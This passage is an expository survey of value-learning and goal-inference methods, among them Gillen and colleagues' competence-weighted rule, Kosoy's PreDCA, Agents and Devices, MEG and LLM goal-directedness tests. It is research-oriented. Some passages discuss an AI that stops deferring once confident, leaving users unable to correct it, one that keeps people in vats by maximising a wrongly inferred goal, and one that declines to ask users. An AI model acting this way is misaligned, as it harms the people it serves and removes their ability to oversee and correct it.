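An observer can assume that agents usually want simple things and are usually good at getting them, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give each assumption. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* explains why assuming perfect competence gives bad results. Suppose we look for the simplest utility function that would make an ideal optimiser such as AIXI behave as people do. The ideal optimiser makes no mistakes, so every human mistake must be part of the utility function, and a machine that maximised this function would treat confirmation bias and the halo effect as goals. We could build every known bias into the optimiser, but any undiscovered bias would still end up in the utility function.

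Gillen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, build on Kosoy's work and leave the amount of error open. They give each utility function U the weight

2^(g(π | U) − K(U))

Here g(π | U) is the random-policy measure, the number of bits by which the agent's policy π beats random policies on U. K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The weight of U doubles with each bit of competence and halves with each bit of program length. Dividing by the total weight of all utility functions turns the weights into probabilities.

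### The assumption behind the rule

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Before looking at any behaviour, the observer gives each utility function its Solomonoff prior, 2^−K(U). He also has some general evidence that the agent is intelligent, written g′, which Gillen and colleagues treat as a noisy reading of g. If he knows the policy π, then

P(U | π, g′) ∝ P(g′ | π, U) · 2^−K(U)

The policy and the utility function together determine g, so the likelihood P(g′ | π, U) depends only on how competent the agent would be if U were its goal. If this likelihood is proportional to 2^g, the rule above follows. An observer who is unsure of the policy averages over the policies they consider possible.

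Gillen and colleagues doubt that the exponential is right for people, because it always favours the goal that makes a person look most competent, and people are far from perfect. A more realistic likelihood would rise quickly with g, then fall beyond some level. They also expect that g and K should be weighted differently, and suggest finding the best weights by trying the method on simpler agents. So far they have implemented only a small example with very few utility functions, policies and environments.

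### An agent in a maze

In an invented example, an agent in a maze could follow any of 1,024 policies, all equally likely under the baseline. Two of them are slightly better than the agent's at reaching the exit, so three policies, including its own, do at least as well. The observer considers four utility functions.

| Utility function | K(U) in bits | Policies at least as good | g in bits | Weight | Share |
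|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 4 | 3 | 8.4 | 21.3 | 96% |
| Do exactly what the agent did | 12 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Everything is equally good | 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Avoid the exit | 5 | 1,022 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

The contrived goal gives the agent a perfect score, but the extra 1.6 bits of competence do not make up for the extra 8 bits of description.

The result depends heavily on the agent's skill. If 100 policies did at least as well as the agent's at reaching the exit, the weight of that goal would fall to 0.64 and its share to 45%. The constant goal would have 35% and the contrived goal 18%. With more than 128 such policies, the constant goal would have the largest share. The exit goal takes 3 more bits to describe than the constant goal, so the observer should prefer it only if the agent's policy is in the best eighth. By the same reasoning, an observer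 would need to see about a million bits of competence to infer a goal that takes a million bits to describe, which matters if human goals are as complicated as many people think.

The inferred goal also depends on how g is weighted against K. If each bit of competence counted double, the less skilled agent's contrived goal would have a probability of 97%. If each bit counted half, reaching the exit would have a probability of only 68%, even for the more skilled agent.

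### Which explanations the rule excludes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity cannot rule out three degenerate explanations, in which the agent follows a routine, perfectly maximises a contrived goal, or perfectly minimises the negated goal. The rule has no separate term for a planner, so it has to weigh each explanation as a utility function. The routine follower has a constant goal and a competence of 0. For the contrived maximiser, K(U) includes the complexity of the whole policy. The minimiser's goal is about as complex, but competence adds nothing to its weight, because no policy does worse at that goal than the agent's own. In the maze, if the negated goal takes 13 bits, its weight is about 0.0001.

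The rule also determines the sign of the goal, which simplicity alone does not. In the maze, reaching the exit has almost 700 times the weight of avoiding it. Likewise, an observer using the rule would conclude that the chess player who loses every game wants to lose. The observer would be wrong if she wanted to win but had a reversed planner.

All of this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. When a reader raised it, the reply on behalf of *Finding Goals in the World Model* was that the method adds a prior favouring more intelligent agents.

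Reading the rule as a claim about how agents choose policies makes that prior explicit. If all 1,024 policies differ in quality, an agent with a given goal adopts each with a probability inversely proportional to its rank. It adopts the best policy 13% of the time, the second best 7%, and the worst about once in 7,700 cases. (Under this reading, the probabilities for each goal must add up to 1, which requires dividing the goal's weight by a number between 1 and 7.5. Reaching the exit would still get at least 81%.) This assumption is plausible for animals and programs that survived some kind of selection, but less so for an agent outside the conditions that shaped it.

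### Sezener's proposal

An earlier proposal, Sezener's *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (2015), offered a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour, relying on simplicity alone. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review* describes the method as using Solomonoff induction to find the simplest pair of programs, one encoding the reward function and the other the agent, that explains a record of actions and observations. Sezener wanted to avoid the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning, such as a near-optimal policy and an environment that is fully observable and never changes. He considered these assumptions reasonable for teaching a robot to grasp objects but unrealistic for learning human values.

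The maze shows how his approach differs from the rule. Suppose someone describes the agent's policy by stating a goal and then picking the policy out of those that do at least as well. If the goal is reaching the exit, the description takes 4 bits for the goal and 1.6 bits to pick one policy out of three, a total of 5.6 bits. The total is 12 bits for the contrived goal, 11 for the constant goal, and 15 for avoiding the exit. These totals give the same weights as the rule, since each weight is 1,024 · 2^−total. The rule therefore searches for the shortest description, but only among descriptions in which the agent's program has this form.

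Sezener allows any program for the agent, including one that pursues its goal as badly as possible. If turning a competent agent into such a program takes one bit, the goal of avoiding the exit needs only 5 + 1 + 1.6 = 7.6 bits. The goal of reaching the exit is then only four times as probable as that of avoiding it, instead of almost 700 times.

Turchin and Denkenberger also object that the method relies entirely on behaviour, some of which is unconscious, and that it equates a person's values with a reward function, ignores internal contradictions, and is uncomputable. They regard its assumption that both programs are simple as a "free lunch" in Armstrong's sense. Most of these objections also apply to the newer rule, which likewise needs K(U) and assumes that a single utility function can represent what someone wants.

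### Slips and habits

Gillen and colleagues expect their method to separate errors from goals, arguing that a lower g will explain irrational behaviour better than a utility function full of complicated exceptions. The coin game can test this claim. A player who wants money guesses "one" in eight of nine rounds and says "two" by mistake in the other. She scores 10.0 bits on the goal of winning money. A goal with an exception for her slip, such as "win money, but say 'two' in round five", raises her score to 14.3 bits, a gain of 4.2 bits. Specifying the slip also takes about 4.2 bits (log₂ 18), because it could have occurred in any of nine rounds and been either of two wrong guesses.

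The gain in competence therefore almost exactly offsets the bits needed to specify the exception. The only remaining penalty is the extra code for stating that there is an exception at all. If that takes 3 bits, the plain goal is about eight times as probable. A second slip changes little, because specifying both takes 7.2 bits and the gain in competence is 7.3. So with a uniform baseline, the claim holds for random slips, but the margin stays the same as evidence accumulates.

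Regular mistakes are a bigger problem because they take few bits to describe. A man who takes an apple every morning and a slice of cake every evening makes 60 choices in 30 days. If he wants apples, he does no better than the average person choosing by coin toss and scores 0.9 bits. If he wants apples in the morning and cake in the evening, he scores 60 bits, and this goal takes only a few more bits to state. The rule will therefore attribute it to him even if he wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation every evening. A baseline that favours simple policies would cut the 60 bits to a few, since a short program produces his routine, but he would still be no better at eating apples.

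### Which random policies to compare with

A uniform baseline has a worse fault when the record is long. Suppose an agent has a program 1,000 bits long and makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices. The goal of making exactly those choices takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, but gives the agent a competence of 10,000 bits. After subtracting description length from competence, a simple, genuine goal of 100 bits at which the agent had a competence of 8,000 would rank more than 1,000 bits lower. Each further choice adds a bit to the agent's competence at the contrived goal and nothing to the goal's description, so an observer who watched a person for long enough would conclude that she wanted to act exactly as her brain made her act.

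The simplicity baseline that Kosoy and Appel recommend prevents this. It limits g to about the length of the agent's own program, here 1,000 bits, so the contrived goal's weight is at most about 1.

If the baseline depends only on program length, however, the genuine goal cannot be distinguished from other goals either. As with the complexity-gap measure, a short search program can turn a computable goal into an optimal policy, so g can exceed K(U) by at most a constant, and no goal's weight can exceed a fixed limit. The baseline therefore also has to penalise running time. Policies that only a long search can find then become rare among random draws, and g can be far greater than K(U) for an agent that follows one.

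### Which environments to test in

The agent's competence also depends on the environments over which the observer averages. Using the true environment is unfair to an agent with false beliefs. In the coin game, the man who wrongly thinks the coins favour heads and the man who wants the house to keep its money both always guess "two". This policy scores 0 bits for the goal of winning money and 5.3 bits for the goal of letting the house keep it. Even if the second goal takes one more bit to describe, it gets about 19 times the weight of the first, so the observer would wrongly infer that the man with the false belief wants the house to keep its money.

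The observer could instead evaluate each policy using the beliefs the agent might have, and subtract the bits needed to describe those beliefs. If the coins favoured heads strongly enough, always guessing "two" would be the only best policy and would score 14.3 bits for winning money. "He wants money and is wrong about the coins" then beats "he wants the house to keep its money" if the false belief takes less than 10 bits to describe, which it easily could. But the second man has the same policy, so the observer would now misunderstand him. The rule tends to favour goals that are hard to achieve, because an agent with an easy goal can never get a high g.

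Capable agents may reveal their beliefs more clearly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from its policy. The model must be more accurate the better the agent performs or the more complex its goals are. This supports the idea that an agent's competence limits what an observer can infer from its policy. But the result concerns agents that can pursue many goals, and it recovers their beliefs, not the goal they would choose for themselves.

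Gillen and colleagues are unsure which environments to use when an AI infers a person's goals. The AI's current beliefs about the world are one option, but they can make the test meaningless. If the person is about to die whatever she does, every policy is equally good and g is 0 for every goal, so only the simplicity prior over goals can distinguish between them. Starting the test at the beginning of her life seems odd, and that moment is hard to identify. With a simplicity prior over environments, like the one in the Legg-Hutter measure, her score would depend mainly on how well she does in extremely simple worlds that look nothing like ours.

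### Whether competent agents have only one goal

Kosoy conjectures that highly intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. To state this formally, suppose a policy scores at least g on the complexity-gap measure, both relative to the utility function U and beliefs ζ and relative to another utility function Ũ and beliefs ζ̃. She conjectures that for any ε > 0, if g is high enough, every optimal policy for Ũ and ζ̃ comes within ε of the highest expected utility for U and ζ.

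This would not identify U. A critic pointed out that two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, so no observer could tell them apart. Kosoy replied that such differences do not matter for her aim, which is to produce behaviour that does well according to the unknown U. If the observed agent were optimal, copying it would be enough. She hopes for results about agents that are optimal only for a certain amount of computation, so that an assistant with more computation could achieve the same goal better than the agent does.

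She also thinks her formal statement is probably false, although a different version may hold. A hypothetical case suggests how it could fail. Suppose an agent is superb at two unrelated, endless series of puzzles, and U rewards both equally. The agent also scores very high relative to a goal that rewards only the first series. An assistant that served this narrower goal perfectly could ignore the second series and lose half the available utility.

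The rule of Gillen and colleagues does better here because it compares goals instead of accepting all that pass a threshold. Including the second series in the goal adds bits to the goal's description, but it also adds the competence, measured in bits, that the agent shows on that series. If she is a superb puzzle-solver, the added competence far exceeds the added description length, so the rule favors the wider goal. A mediocre solver's added competence may be smaller than the added description length, and an observer would then conclude that she does not care about the second series.

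### PreDCA

Kosoy proposed using this kind of inference in an AI that would serve its user without being given a description of what the user wants. Her protocol, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory in which she and Appel defined the random-policy measure. An AI built on this theory has hypotheses about the physical world and about the outputs of programs. To find out whether the universe runs a certain program, it considers whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. For instance, if a different output would have made a robot turn left instead of right, the universe runs that program.

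The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The person who switched it on is a precursor. Her cat may be one too, because it could have chewed through the power cable, and so may distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth.

The AI then has to pick out the user. Her competence should be in the human range, and she should fit a rough model of human beings based on neuroscience. She should also be close to the AI, meaning that what it displays almost immediately affects what she sees. Kosoy measures this by the mutual information between the AI's actions and each agent's observations. When many programs could have produced the user's actions, the AI chooses the one with the highest g − K(U).

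This step also has to protect the AI against simulation hypotheses, in which some agent runs a simulation designed to make the AI believe that this agent is its user. Such a hypothesis could be simpler than a full description of our universe, so a simplicity prior might favour it. Kosoy would have the AI discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

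Finally, the AI infers the user's utility function from the policy the user had before the AI existed, and acts to maximise it. Relying on this earlier policy prevents the AI from making its task easier by changing what the user wants. With several users or hypotheses, it combines their utility functions. Kosoy's method does not require users to be perfectly rational. She suspects that imperfect competence leaves their utility functions somewhat ambiguous, and that the AI could resolve this arbitrarily or cautiously.

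She lists three main weaknesses:

- The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. If a hypothesis already states that a certain person builds the AI, then supposing that she does not build it contradicts the hypothesis, and it is unclear what should follow. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the person's action open.
- She has no concrete plan for a sufficiently reliable classifier, which would require knowledge from outside computer science.
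- Once the AI is confident that it has identified its precursors correctly, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function demands. Someone who notices a mistake at that point may be unable to correct it.

The last weakness makes errors in the inference especially serious, and the preference for simple goals can cause them. Suppose one utility function values a certain chemical state of the brain, and another values happiness as people would understand it after careful reflection. In ordinary life, people pursue both about equally well, so g is similar for the two. If the second takes 50 more bits to describe, the rule makes the first about 10¹⁵ times as probable. An AI that maximized the first might keep people in vats. The two goals require different actions only in situations that the user has never faced, so her behaviour before the AI existed provides little evidence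 about which goal she has.

### Finding a person in a world model

Gillen and colleagues designed a simpler scheme for an AI that learns a predictive model of the world and then searches for the best actions. One component, the "Agentometer", looks for agents in the world model and estimates the operator's policy, using a program that recognises the operator. Another, the "Utiliscope", uses the rule to assign a probability to each utility function the operator may have. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted results score well on those utility functions.

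A reader asked why a precise formula for competence is needed if one can already find representations of agents in the AI's world model. One could look at what becomes active when the AI thinks about its operator and read the operator's preferences from that. The reply was that an advanced AI may represent people in ways that nobody would recognise. A measure of competence should still work in that case, because it depends on how well a computation achieves goals, not on how it is built. The difficult part is listing the computations in a neural network that one could measure.

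Such a list would include much besides people. Gillen and colleagues expect that chess programs and evolution, for example, could have simpler goals and higher scores than any human. If g − K(U) is 900 bits for a chess program and 200 for the operator, an AI that looked for the strongest agent would serve the chess program. The rule correctly infers the chess program's goal, but it doesn't determine which agent to help, so the AI has to rely on the program that recognises the operator. PreDCA makes recognition easier by requiring that the user be causally responsible for the AI, which excludes most chess programs.

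Another problem is that K(U) depends on the language used to describe U, and therefore on the concepts in the world model. In the maze, reaching the exit took 4 bits, which assumes that the language has a short word for "exit". If the language has only coordinates and wall segments, the same goal might take 12 bits. Its weight would then fall from 21.3 to 0.08 and its share to 10%, and the constant goal would have the largest share, even though the agent's behavior was the same. Gillen and colleagues acknowledge that a world model with unfamiliar concepts could lead to strange utility functions for this reason. Changing the reference machine has the same effect.

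Another reader objected to how the AI would use its conclusions. Suppose, with slightly simplified numbers, that the AI assigns a 60% probability to people wanting permanent electrical stimulation of the pleasure centres. Stimulating them is worth 100 if they want it and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 20. Asking first, if it has no downside, should be worth 60, because the AI would go ahead only if people wanted it to. But an AI that has turned its current uncertainty into one fixed, averaged utility function values stimulation at 20 whatever people answer. It values asking at only 12, because there is a 40% chance that it would then have to leave them alone, so it would refuse to ask. To avoid this, the AI has to treat the user's true utility function as an unknown fact that further evidence can reveal.

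### People without a stable utility function

Some critics reject the premise that there is a utility function to find. Turchin and Denkenberger report several difficulties that Kaj Sotala has raised for the utility function model. It does not easily represent internal conflicts or preferences about one's own preferences, leaves out inner experience, does not allow for values that change, and provides no way to extend existing values to new situations. They also cite Armstrong's example of someone who does not want to live beyond a hundred but will want, every year, to live until the next.

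According to Gillen and colleagues, if people are fairly good at maximising some utility function they would endorse, the method should find something close to it. If people are very bad at achieving anything they would endorse, the method will return some simple function whose maximum they would hate. The researchers think the first case is more likely but regard this as an empirical question.

Kosoy is more confident. In a passage that Turchin and Denkenberger quote, she argues that values are as natural a concept as intelligence, and that even aliens would have them. She conjectures that there is a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality in which human values are well defined once one knows what a human is. These values need not be perfectly precise. The Sun's centre of mass isn't either, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. The comparison helps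 only if the remaining candidates for someone's utility function lead to similar outcomes, which the two kinds of happiness in the vat example do not.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) tries to replace the utility function with a richer model of human values. It argues that these values have a rational structure in which some generate others. An observer could therefore use Bayesian models of how people reason to infer a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. This might help in situations that the person has never faced. For example, someone who values her friends' honesty probably does not want a machine that imitates friends. This structure also suggests a different way of counting bits, since a long list of values may have a short description if a few of them generate the rest.

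*On Goal-Models* proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The essay calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and does not yet offer anything that could replace U in the rule.

One reader of *Finding Goals in the World Model* argues instead that the AI should model people as they want to be modelled, by letting what it learns about their preferences influence which model of them it selects. The man who eats cake every evening could then say that he wants the AI to treat the cake as a weakness, and the AI would take this into account even if another model predicted his meals more simply. The AI might keep a separate, more accurate model for making predictions. The reader has not formalised the proposal, because doing so would require, among other things, a measure of how much a model resembles an agent and a way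 to compare plans that use different concepts.

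## Testing whether an observed system has a goal at all

A method that searches for the best utility function will return one for a falling stone just as it would for a person. An observer may therefore need to check whether it makes sense to treat a system as having goals before trying to infer what they are.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the physical stance, which explains a system by its physical make-up, from the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

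### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests whether a system has a goal by comparing two kinds of description. A device description states how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent description states a goal from which the observer works out the responses. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board position, but describing it as a device means listing a huge number of weights, whereas the agent description "it wants to win at Go" is short.

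The observer considers many possible devices d with prior weights w_d, and many possible goals u with prior weights w_u. The probability of the recorded actions is then

M_d = Σ w_d · P(actions | observations, d)

if the system is a device, and

M_g = Σ w_u · P(actions | observations, u)

if it is an agent. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The agent may make mistakes. With an error rate of ε, it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer does not know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If there are A actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the agent takes it in k of T steps, the average is

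P(actions | u) = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k) · (A − 1)^(T−k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. For ten steps with four actions each, a perfect record has a probability of 1/11 and a record with one mistake 1/330. Guessing at random would produce any particular record about once in a million times, so one slip weakens the agent description but leaves it far ahead of chance.

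In theory, both sets of weights could come from the Solomonoff prior. Orseau and colleagues describe the result for goals as an inversion of AIXI. However, as with the complexity-gap measure, program length alone is not enough to tell agents from devices. A short planning program turns any goal into a device, so no amount of evidence can favour "agent" by more than a fixed factor.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior for devices that also penalises running time. This can overcorrect in favour of agents, because the time agents spend planning is not penalised, and everything may then look like an agent. As a possible correction, they propose counting each bit of the goal's description twice. They did not test any of these priors.

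### Trajectories in a grid world

Their experiments use much shorter lists of candidates. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The only candidate goals are to reach a particular balloon, and the four are weighted equally. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the content of the cell in front of it. This gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rule tables, and devices may also deviate from their tables.

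The experimenters chose the triangle's path in each case. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each description, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |
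| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The straight run favours "agent" by about 900 to 1, and the slow run by almost 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy approach to it is strong evidence of a goal.

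Orseau and colleagues classify the system that changes balloons as an agent only because their model for this path lets an agent switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.1, and the system would be classified as a device.

The random path shows that the test only compares the two descriptions with each other. Giving every move a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The triangle is rated 92% likely to be a device only because the device model predicts slightly less badly than the other model.

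The wall-follower is a less convincing example. Orseau and colleagues admit that it could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but they find the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" more natural. Their experiment can't be used to compare these explanations, because avoiding walls is not on the list of goals.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as an agent or a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which a utility function predicts the system's actions better than chance.

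In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese yields no definite prediction until one also says how competent the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that the mouse could attain. For each level, they take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. In environments where the current state is all the agent needs to know, these policies have the form

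π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q_β(s, a))

This is the noisy rationality of inverse reinforcement learning, except that β may also be zero or negative. Q_β(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, with a bonus for keeping later choices random. MEG is the predictive success of the best of these policies, minus that of pure chance:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A))]

The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and the average E over the histories that its actual policy π produces.

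Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actions is −0.50. Predicting at chance gives an average of −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Searching over β makes the measure independent of the units of utility. With β fixed at 1, doubling all utilities would raise the average logarithm for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behavior had not changed. MacDermott and colleagues prove that U and aU + b always give the same MEG, as long as a is not 0. They also prove that MEG is 0 for a system that acts at random and for any goal that the system's actions cannot affect. The maximum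 MEG is the sum of ln A over all decisions, so a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

Another theorem covers systems that can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Such a system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of distant goals without waiting to see the later outcome.

For a known utility function, the algorithm works as follows.

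1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision, where Q_β is just the expected reward, using Q_β(s, a) = E[r + (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q_β(s′, a′))]. The sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.
3. Compare the expected utility of π with that of π_β. Raise β if π earns more, and lower it if π earns less.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the two utilities match.

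The difference in expected utility is the slope of the predictive score as β changes, and the score has no local maximum below the global one, so the search finds the global maximum. If the utility function is unknown, a neural network takes its place, and the algorithm adjusts the network together with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

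The observer also has to decide what the unknown utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the network can learn a contrived goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

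One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the agent must reach a goal in the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square towards it. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and any other square −1. The optimal policy had a MEG of 37.8 for this reward. Departing from the optimal action 10% of the time reduced the score to 2.4, and error rates of 30% and 50% reduced it to 0.95 and 0.20. With an unknown utility function, the corresponding scores were 34.3, 26.1, 11.0 and 2.9.

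The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 seems too large for an error rate of 10%. A likely cause is that MEG's model assumes serious mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones, while these agents erred as often next to the cliff as anywhere else. A learned utility function can partly account for this by giving the cliff a smaller penalty. The optimal policy's score of 34.3 is only a lower bound, since the best utility function must predict at least as well as the true reward, which scored 37.8.

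In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. MEG for the true reward was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They interpret this as a decline, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying, although the score rose slightly at four squares. The scores for an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares explained it better than the true reward did.

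### Which goals and beliefs an observer may ascribe

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, look for all the goals and beliefs that are consistent with a system's behaviour, whether or not they are useful for prediction. The observer knows the system's complete policy and imagines an environment for it, with a success signal that may occur at any step but that the system does not see. The paper calls this combination a teleo-environment. If no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once, the observer may describe the system as believing that it is in this environment and wanting success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, so the system's beliefs may be false.

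Every system can be described as acting optimally given some goal and beliefs. Where success is impossible, for example, all policies are equally good. A stricter condition requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one, so that the goal and beliefs fully determine its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy can meet this condition if and only if it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, which would all have to do equally well for the mixture to be optimal, so it can't be the only optimal policy. For any deterministic policy, one can imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible, much like the hell in a dogmatic prior.

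McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge for *Agents and Devices*, because an agent could have any deterministic behaviour. Orseau and colleagues could reply that a simplicity prior gives an environment built to enforce one policy as little weight as a contrived goal. McGregor and colleagues use no such weights, and they say that having no way to rank descriptions is a crucial gap in their framework. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that neither behaviour nor a system's internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Orseau and colleagues would not necessarily object, since their probability is explicitly relative to an observer's priors.

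The ascribed beliefs can also change with experience. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any new observation the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated one. The update resembles Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not yet occurred. In their example, the system's first step either succeeds and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y. Succeeding again in X requires action A, while succeeding in Y requires action B. Even if X has a probability of 90% and the system cannot tell the two apart, it should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and what happens there no longer matters. An observer who saw it choose B might wrongly conclude that it was confident of being in Y.

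Limited agents are harder to describe. The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers policies that are optimal only within a restricted class, such as those without memory. In a simple version of a classic puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely optimal for an agent without memory. However, McGregor and colleagues show that their rule for updating beliefs does not apply to such a driver.

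### Four mice

The cheese example shows how the three approaches treat different kinds of failure. Suppose a mouse chooses left or right ten times, with the cheese on each side five times. Suppose also that the only goal on the list is getting the cheese, and that a device has a separate tendency to go left or right for each position of the cheese.

| Mouse | Probability that it is an agent | MEG per choice, for getting cheese | A goal and belief that fit |
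|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 77% | 0.69 | Wants cheese and trusts its eyes |
| Goes to the cheese 8 times, with one slip on each side | 65% | 0.19 | Only goals for which the slips cost nothing |
| Always goes left | 1% | 0 | Wants cheese and believes it is always on the left |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 77% | 0.69 | Dislikes cheese, or wants it and believes it is always on the other side |

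Noise in an agent's actions gradually lowers the scores defined by Orseau and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues. The approach of McGregor and colleagues doesn't allow for genuine mistakes unless one restricts the class of policies, because an agent that sometimes takes a worse action is not optimal.

The mouse that always goes left may have a false belief or just a habit. It scores 0 for getting cheese, the same as a mouse that moves at random. If we allow its utility to depend on where it ends up instead of on the cheese, its MEG is 0.69.

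A mouse that always goes away from the cheese looks as much like an agent as one that always goes towards it. With two actions, averaging over all error rates gives "wants cheese and always errs" the same probability as "dislikes cheese and never errs". This is the planner-reward ambiguity again, and assuming that agents err less than half the time can resolve it. With four actions, constant error is a much worse explanation, because the model spreads errors evenly over the three wrong actions. MEG gives minimisers a high score because it allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, but keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

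### Tests of language models

None of these scores distinguishes a system that does not try from one that tries and lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of its abilities − random result)

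All three results are averages. A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse than chance. Suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and a model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. Even a clumsy model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

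The tasks involve three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In Information Gathering, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The Combined Task requires measuring, planning and building.

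Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. For Information Gathering, they asked the model only for the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 rounds in which a builder made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was clearly fully goal-directed in Information Gathering or the Combined Task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that their shortfall may be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, said it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

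The models ranked in roughly the same order by score in all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait. This order differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models at Plan and Execute, so its score on that task was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in Information Gathering, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer did not matter made its results worse.

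The longer conversation does not fully explain why models do worse. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

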